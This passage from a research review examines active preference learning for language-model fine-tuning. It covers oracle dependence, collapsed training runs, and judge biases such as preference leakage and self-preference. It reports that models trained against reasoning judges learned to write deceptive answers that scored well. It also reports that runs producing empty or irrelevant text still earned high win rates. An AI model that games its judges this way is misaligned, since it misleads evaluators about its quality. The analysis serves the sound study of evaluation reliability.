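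The size of the gain changes with the oracle. For Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, the gains under GPT-5-mini and Beaver differ by 0.190, or about four standard errors (SE = 0.046). The gain under GPT-5-mini differs from the gain under each of the other two reward models by at least eight standard errors. For Llama-3.2-3B on helpfulness, the gains under DeBERTa and Skywork differ by 0.159, or more than six standard errors.

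Part of the helpfulness difference could be a ceiling effect, since the random run under DeBERTa already had a win rate of 0.961. Log-odds partly correct for this by stretching the scale near 0 and 1. In log-odds, the gains are −0.83 under DeBERTa and −1.57 under Skywork, so a large difference remains.

There is no good evidence that changing the oracle reverses the sign of the gain. On UltraFeedback, APL did worse than random selection under DeBERTa and better under Skywork for all three models, but the positive gains are all within the noise. The three GPT-5 sizes gave similar gains, but they belong to the same family, so their agreement is weak evidence of what an unrelated oracle would do.

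### Runs that lost general ability

The largest gains in the table come from training failures. Oh and colleagues measured each model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after DPO, and in some runs the model lost much of its general ability.

In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as the oracle, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 updates and to 4 after 300. From update 500 onwards, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate was above 0.70. A Llama-3.2-3B run with DeBERTa produced fluent but irrelevant text. When asked what naphthalene does, the model made a claim about an election.

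In 9 of the 54 groups of three runs, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points, with a standard deviation above 14. This would happen if one run lost 26 to 31 points and the other two lost at most about 4. The win rates fit the same pattern. With Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa and random selection, the average on harmlessness was 0.737 with a standard deviation of 0.387. Two runs near 0.96 and one near 0.29 would give those values. APL averaged 0.965, so its gain of 0.228 would disappear without the one failed run. By the same reasoning, the gain of 0.185 for Gemma-2B under DeBERTa would also disappear.

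Oh and colleagues suggest that APL may protect against such failures, pointing mainly to Gemma-2B on harmlessness. Across all the tasks, failures appear in six groups with random selection and three with APL. If each group contains one failed run, that is 6 of 81 runs against 3 of 81. Even if failures were equally likely under both methods, nine of them would split at least this unevenly about half the time. Their abstract concludes, more cautiously, that APL doesn't reduce these failures much better than random selection.

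A weak oracle isn't the whole explanation either. The clearest case of a high win rate alongside falling accuracy did come from DeBERTa, the weak oracle. With Qwen3-1.7B and random selection on harmlessness, the win rate was 0.979 while accuracy fell by 5.3 points, with a standard deviation of only 1.5. But on helpfulness, accuracy rose in all six groups that used DeBERTa. On UltraFeedback, five of the six groups that used Skywork, the strong reward model, show the pattern of a failed run.

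The oracle also affected which selection method preserved more ability. For Llama-3.2-3B on harmlessness, APL finished 1.1 points above random selection under GPT-5-mini and 1.0 point below it under Skywork. Both differences exceed three standard errors.

### Differences other than the oracle

The training settings also changed between these runs. Oh and colleagues used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and a maximum length of 512 tokens with reward models as oracles, but $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and 1,024 tokens with GPT-5 models. They describe the second configuration as a way to stabilise Qwen2.5-7B, so it is unclear which one they used when GPT-5-mini labelled pairs for the three smaller models. Each comparison between the two selection methods is fair because both use the same settings. But a different learning rate could explain why the gain under GPT-5-mini differs from the others, and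 why no run with a GPT-5 oracle shows the failure pattern. The comparison of DeBERTa and Skywork on helpfulness doesn't have this problem.

The oracles may also have applied different criteria. The GPT-5 prompt for dialogue lists six qualities, including helpfulness, harmlessness, completeness and clarity. If the same prompt produced the training labels, GPT-5-mini could have chosen a more helpful answer even on the harmlessness task. The prompts stayed fixed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of its instructions.

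Oh and colleagues are also slightly unclear about which model judged the results. They mention a separate evaluation judge when describing their method, but in the experimental details they measure each win rate with the judge used in that setting and describe the GPT-5 models as both annotator and evaluator. The more specific description is probably correct. If so, the gains in the table come from different evaluation judges, and a gain of 0.05 under one may not be equivalent to a gain of 0.05 under another.

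The experiment differs from the first APL study in several ways. It uses a version of the hybrid rule, whereas Muldrew and colleagues recommended margin alone, and it trains the model without restarts. Each run also uses more than ten times as many labels. The published win rates cover only the end of training, so they would show no gain if a rule made the model learn faster at first but reach the same final level. In the first study, the gain on film reviews was largest at 256 labels and had shrunk by two thirds at 768.

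Lin and colleagues give a reason to expect such a decline. As training continues, the model ranks more pairs correctly, so a pair with a large margin is increasingly likely to be one it has little left to learn from. The APL rule did badly after the first round in their experiments with Llama-2-7B, which fits this explanation. Measuring win rates after a few hundred labels would show whether the runs by Oh and colleagues declined in the same way.

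### Large gains under a single oracle

Melikidze and colleagues used one oracle, Qwen3-235B, and found large gains with their two rules for selecting answer pairs with a large quality gap. To predict quality, they trained 20 small neural networks on top of a frozen reward model. They used the average prediction as an answer's estimated score and the spread of the predictions as a measure of its uncertainty.

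One of the rules, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a random score for each answer from its range of plausible scores and picks the answer with the highest draw. It then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest. The other rule, DeltaUCB, uses no random draws and picks the pair with the largest gap between one answer's highest plausible score and the other's lowest.

The table shows gains over random selection in the mean score on four benchmarks. The last column gives the gain for the best of the three bandit rules tested.

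| Source of prompts | DRTS | DeltaUCB | Best bandit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +0.081 | +0.074 | −0.023 |
| Skywork | +0.068 | +0.062 | −0.021 |
| UltraFeedback and Skywork | +0.047 | +0.064 | −0.026 |
| Tulu 3 | +0.055 | +0.062 | −0.032 |

The pattern holds for every source of prompts, though the UltraFeedback gains are probably slightly overstated. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated selection and training with five seeds, the two rules' average scores were 0.013 and 0.019 lower than in the main results. Measured against the same random run, the gains would be about 0.07 and 0.055, still many times larger than the standard deviation of 0.006 between seeds. More than half of the DRTS gain on UltraFeedback comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

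These gains don't contradict the results of Oh and colleagues, because selection by quality gap needs answers that vary widely in quality. Melikidze and colleagues choose from the answers of 30 models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, so the best and worst answers to a prompt can differ enormously. In Oh and colleagues' loop, a single model writes all the candidates. When Melikidze and colleagues limited the pool to its 15 largest models, DRTS did much worse, while a pool of the five largest and five smallest remained competitive with the full one.

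All five seeds used the same answers and the same scores from Qwen3-235B, so $\sigma$ is small and $\tau$ is unknown in the formula for several oracles.

Estimating $\tau$ with a second oracle would have taken little extra compute. Scoring all 30 answers to every UltraFeedback prompt took an estimated 600 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), and the selection loop took 32. The whole project used about 200,000. A second oracle of similar size would therefore have added about 0.3% for labelling, plus the compute needed to repeat the selection and the fine-tuning. A relabelling test, which scores only the selected answers again, would take about 40 GPU-hours, because each rule uses only 2 of the 30 answers to a prompt.

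### Oracles in other active studies

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with only one oracle per dataset. For WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, they used the same DeBERTa reward model that Oh and colleagues chose as a weak oracle. They reported average rewards and win rates, which can rise even while a model loses general ability. The risk of such a loss was probably smaller in their runs, which added only 50 labels per round. A benchmark test before and after training would show whether it occurred.

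Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, used the labels that came with a dataset of about 62,000 pairs. Their method, ADPO, trains on a pair's dataset label when the model's implicit reward margin is small, and on the model's own preference when the margin is large. The printed formula reverses this condition, but the number of labels used rose with the margin threshold, which fits the description in the text.

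With 32,000 labels, ADPO averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks. Ordinary DPO averaged 58.60 after 35,700 labels and 58.66 after all 62,000. ADPO's advantage came from the pairs that the model labelled itself, rather than from choosing better pairs to label. When Ji and colleagues left out the self-labelled pairs, the average fell to between 58.44 and 58.50, even with 38,000 to 43,000 labels from the dataset. The selection gain, as defined for the other studies, was therefore slightly negative. The differences are small enough that confirming them would require several seeds. Changing the oracle in ADPO would directly affect only about half of the training labels, since the rest come from the model itself.

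Du and colleagues varied the oracle far more widely, but without fine-tuning a language model. Using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, they tested 17 language-model judges with 15 labelling budgets and 15 random splits of the data, for 3,825 combinations in total. Their rule selects pairs that are informative about human preferences after allowing for the judge's bias, which is estimated partly from human labels. They fitted a reward model to the selected labels and calculated how far a simulated policy based on it fell short of the best one. The rule reduced this shortfall by 29.1% on average compared with a matching rule that ignored the bias when choosing pairs.

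| Study | Source of labels | Oracles compared | Result of active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1 | Better than random |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward model | 1 per dataset | ActiveDPO better than random, APL mixed |
| Ji and colleagues | Labels supplied with the dataset | 1 | No gain without the model's own labels |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 1 | Quality-gap rules better than random, bandit rules worse |
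| Oh and colleagues | Three reward models and three GPT-5 models | 6, not all on every task | APL no better than random, often worse |
| Du and colleagues | Language-model judges and people | 17 | Allowing for bias better than ignoring it |

The main result of Du and colleagues compares two active rules, so it doesn't show how much either improves on random selection. But a similar simulation could include a random control and test many oracles with little compute. A researcher could then do full training runs only for the two oracles whose simulated gains differ most.

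## Evaluating the fine-tuned model with a different judge

The oracle is the easiest judge to use after training, because its prompt is already written and tested. Muldrew et al. and Oh et al. both measured win rates this way. Using the oracle makes the evaluation circular, because the win rate measures how well the model has learned the oracle's preferences.

### What a circular win rate measures

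Suppose an oracle favours summaries with many details, even irrelevant ones. An active run learns to add such details from 200 labels, while a random run needs 400. If both runs stop at 200 labels, the oracle prefers the active run's summaries, even though they are no better for readers who don't want the extra details.

A circular win rate, where the oracle also judges the fine-tuned model, is the right measure for some purposes. A researcher comparing acquisition functions may want to know how many labels the model needs under each one to learn a fixed target. The oracle defines that target, and any other judge would add disagreements unrelated to selection. But a circular win rate is poor evidence that active selection produces answers people prefer, or that one oracle trains better models than another.

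Using the same oracle to label the training data and judge the results distorts comparisons between oracles more than it distorts the selection gain. The active and random runs are trained on labels from the same oracle, so both benefit when it judges them, and part of the benefit cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If two models are trained on labels from different oracles and one of those oracles is the judge, only the model trained on the judge's labels benefits.

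*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) gives an example of a judge's preference passing into a model. Qian trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write short Chinese essays that sounded less machine-made, using GLM-5.3-Flash both to label the DPO pairs and to judge the results. After training on 89 pairs, the model won 83% of 24 comparisons with its starting version, counting ties as half. But GLM had preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs it labelled consistently, and the median essay shrank from 237 to 151 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. Training on 240 pairs cut the median to 75. Qian rejected that last model without using the judge, because it failed a length check set in advance.

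### When the judge is related to the training data

Choosing a judge other than the oracle doesn't guarantee independence. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) studied judges that favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each write answers to 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

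With Mistral-7B as the student, the winner on AlpacaEval 2.0 depended on the judge. The figures are percentages of comparisons won.

| Judge | Student trained on GPT-4o's answers | Student trained on Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8 | 63.2 |

The preference leakage score summarises such a table. Let $a$ be one student's win rate according to the model that wrote its training data, and $b$ its win rate according to the other judge. If there are no ties, the definition simplifies to

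$$\text{PLS} = \frac{a-b}{(a+b)(2-a-b)},$$

which is close to $a-b$ when the students are evenly matched. Here it is 18.4%.

Across two student models and two benchmarks, the score ranged from 13% to 37% for pairs of judges that included Gemini, and from −1.5% to 2.3% for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero means the two judges agree about the students, which they would also do if they shared a bias. The score also can't show which judge is biased, so Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Relative to the human choices, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least.

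These students copied whole answers, whereas an oracle in active preference fine-tuning only chooses between answers. In a closer test, GPT-4o and Gemini labelled pairs for DPO, and the average score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%, with 7.7% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs for DPO, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An effect of five points could still determine which of two oracles looks better when their models differ by only a few points.

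The company that made a judge is a poor indicator of its independence. The table gives the average score for different relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data came from a model that had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company, same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

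In the second row, a Mistral model wrote the training data, yet this barely weakened the judges' preferences. Few developers disclose which models' outputs they trained on, so a judge from another company may have a similar hidden connection to the oracle. In a study like Melikidze and colleagues', where 30 models write the answers, researchers should check how the judge is related to those models as well as to the oracle.

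Much of this bias seems to come from style. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers without changing their meaning. Removing stylistic habits cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting instead cut it to 9.8%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, so asking a judge whether it is connected to a model doesn't protect against the bias.

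Two judges can also make the same mistakes without any such connection. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against reasoning judges learned to write deceptive answers that also scored well on Arena-Hard.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also favour the trained model because the two belong to the same family, whichever oracle supplied the labels. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that leading models rated their own text higher than other text that people considered equally good. The bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing.

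A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using tasks with checkable answers. They paired answers from 11 judges with answers from seven other models and looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. On 500 maths problems, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answers were correct. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

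These figures are compatible because the model's answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs. If it picks its own answer in 95 of those 96 pairs and in 3 of the other 4, then 97% of its picks for its own answer are correct, although it misjudges three quarters of the pairs in which its answer is wrong.

Even those misjudgements needn't reflect favouritism. A judge that can't solve a problem may be guessing, and would then choose its own wrong answer half the time. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the effect measured by earlier methods, and about half of the individual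 results lost statistical significance.

The remaining self-preference is large for some judges. On 58 general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answer 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. On open-ended instructions, the excess was 23 points for Gemma-2 9B and 12 for Qwen2.5-32B, though other language models decided which answers were worse. The correction identifies the cause of a bad judgement but doesn't improve the judgement, so a judge that guesses on hard questions is still a poor evaluator even if it has no preference for itself.

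Other studies that control for quality also find that self-preference varies widely between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a bias towards their own answers in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in weaker Claude models, and a bias against its own answers in Llama 3 8B. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each choice. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score even when the label was false. An evaluation prompt should therefore never reveal which model wrote an answer.

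In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much judges favour other models from their own family. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers from those families on 194 prompts, seeing every pair in both orders, for 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers. The table gives each family's average win rate, with a tie counted as half a win. The last column compares each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three.

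| Family | Own family's judge | Other three judges | Difference between judges | Difference between families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | +7.6 | −0.4 |

The last column mostly reflects the quality of the models' answers, which is why Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi unbiased. Qwen's answers were the strongest, so every judge tended to favour them, while Yi's were the weakest. Comparing judges on the same family's answers removes this difference, and Qwen and Yi then show the same bias.

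Judges favoured their own family's answers by an average of 6.7 points. Adjusting for human verdicts didn't reduce this bias on the 248 comparisons where two annotators agreed. Familiarity may explain part of it, because judges assigned each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned tokens in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated bias by 61%, but a judge may assign text a higher probability partly because the text is good, so the cause is still uncertain.

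### What second judges and prompts have found

Researchers can test a conclusion by having other judges score the same saved answers. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) did this for P-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the usual rewards for users with similar tastes. The paper compared P-GRPO with ordinary GRPO on describing music and writing book reviews. The training rewards came from similarity to reference texts, so neither evaluation judge was used in training. The table shows P-GRPO's win rates, in percent, with three versions of the evaluation prompt.

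| Task | Judge | Minimal prompt | Structured prompt | Strict criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | GPT-OSS-120B | 51.8 | 54.6 | 50.1 |
| Music | Gemma-2-27B | 52.6 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Books | GPT-OSS-120B | 70.0 | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| Books | Gemma-2-27B | 75.0 | 69.7 | 67.3 |

P-GRPO won in all twelve combinations, although the judges often disagreed about individual answers. Their kappa was 0.52 for music and 0.46 for books. If the kappa for books applies to the minimal prompt and there were no ties, the judges disagreed on about 22% of pairs, with Gemma alone choosing P-GRPO on 13% and GPT-OSS alone on 8%. Most of these disagreements offset each other, so the two win rates differed by only five points.

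The evidence is strong for books and weak for music. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of comparisons, but even with 1,000, a win rate of 50.1% would be indistinguishable from a draw. All twelve results come from the same trained models, so they aren't independent confirmations. Adding more judges and prompts can't show whether another training run would give the same winner.

Similar checks in other papers have mostly given the same ranking as the original judge. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), two judges that had supplied no training signal re-scored three versions of a Llama model. The versions ranked in the same order by quality in all eight combinations of judge and benchmark, and by win rate in seven. In the eighth, the win rates of the top two versions differed by 0.005. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) improves prompts rather than training models. Judges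 from other model families re-scored answers produced with its prompts and with those of a rival method, and the answers from its prompts scored higher with every judge.

Li and colleagues found that changing the judge reversed which student model won, probably because each student had learned from one of the judges. Rewriting the evaluation prompt also changed the size of the bias. The leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard and fell from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval.

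An outside judge is more important when comparing two oracles than when comparing active and random selection under one oracle. If either of the two oracles is also the judge, the comparison resembles the student experiment. With a single oracle, both models have learned from the same source, as in the P-GRPO case.

### Evidence without a model judge

Human comparisons directly measure whether people prefer the new answers. If people preferred the active run's answers to the random run's in 54% of comparisons, detecting that preference with 80% probability would take about 1,200 comparisons, which should be spread over several seeds. At AlpacaFarm's crowdworker price, they would cost around $370. Qian's two rounds of human evaluation had 24 and 16 comparisons, enough to detect only preferences of about 85% or more. Even in a large study, evaluators can miss factual errors that they lack the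 knowledge to spot.

Tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems or code that has to pass tests, can be scored without a judge. But they cover only part of what preference training is meant to improve. A summary, for example, has no single correct answer. Some outputs can be partly checked. For APL's film reviews, a separate sentiment classifier could measure whether the text is positive, as Rafailov and colleagues did, but it would not detect repetition or poor grammar.

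General ability tests can detect damage, such as the drop in benchmark accuracy that Oh and colleagues found alongside high win rates. But they are weak evidence of whether the answers have improved, and they miss some kinds of damage. In Qian's first successful run, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, changed only from 49.8% to 49.0%, while the median essay lost more than a third of its length. Measuring length and repetition takes almost no effort and would have revealed the problem immediately.

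### Reading an oracle-by-judge table

When a study uses several oracles, scoring each resulting model with every judge can separate better answers from closer matches to the oracle's preferences. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) reports such scores from only one judge. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model with four different training judges and used GPT-OSS-120B to grade all the results. The score rose from 7.2 before training to 13.6 when the model judged itself, 17.9 with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the training judge, and 17.2 with a smaller GPT-OSS model, which was used for 140 training steps instead of 200. Scores from a single grader can rank the training judges, but they can't show whether the grader is biased towards one of them.

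The next table uses invented numbers. Each cell gives two win rates against the same reference answers, the first for random selection and the second for active selection, followed by the gain in brackets.

| Training oracle | Judged by A | Judged by B | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 → 68 (+8) | 55 → 58 (+3) | 54 → 57 (+3) |
| B | 54 → 56 (+2) | 62 → 67 (+5) | 56 → 60 (+4) |

The gains are 8 and 5 points in the diagonal cells, where a model's oracle is also its judge. Within a row, the trained models stay the same and only the judge changes. In the first row, the gain falls from 8 points to 3 when B or people judge the same answers, so 5 of the 8 points depend on A's particular preferences. Active selection still beats random selection in every cell, by 3 or 4 points when people judge.

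Each column compares the oracles under one judge. Each judge rates the active model trained with its own labels higher, judge A by 12 points and judge B by 9. People prefer the model trained with B by 3 points. The diagonal cells, 68 and 67, can't be meaningfully compared because both the model and the judge differ.

The size of the circular advantage comes from all four cells with model judges. For active selection it is

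$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(68+67)-(58+56)\big] = 10.5$$

points. This calculation cancels any overall difference in quality between the models, and any general tendency of one judge to give higher win rates. The same calculation for random selection gives 6.5 points. In this example, active selection has therefore strengthened the models' fit to their own oracle's taste by 4 points, in addition to producing answers that people like better.

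With nine seeds and 1,024 test prompts, each model judge needs about 37,000 calls to evaluate the active and random models for both oracles. Filling the human column costs more, but it can reveal a bias that the model judges share. If A and B both showed gains of 6 points in every cell while human raters found none, the judges' agreement would reflect a shared bias rather than better answers.
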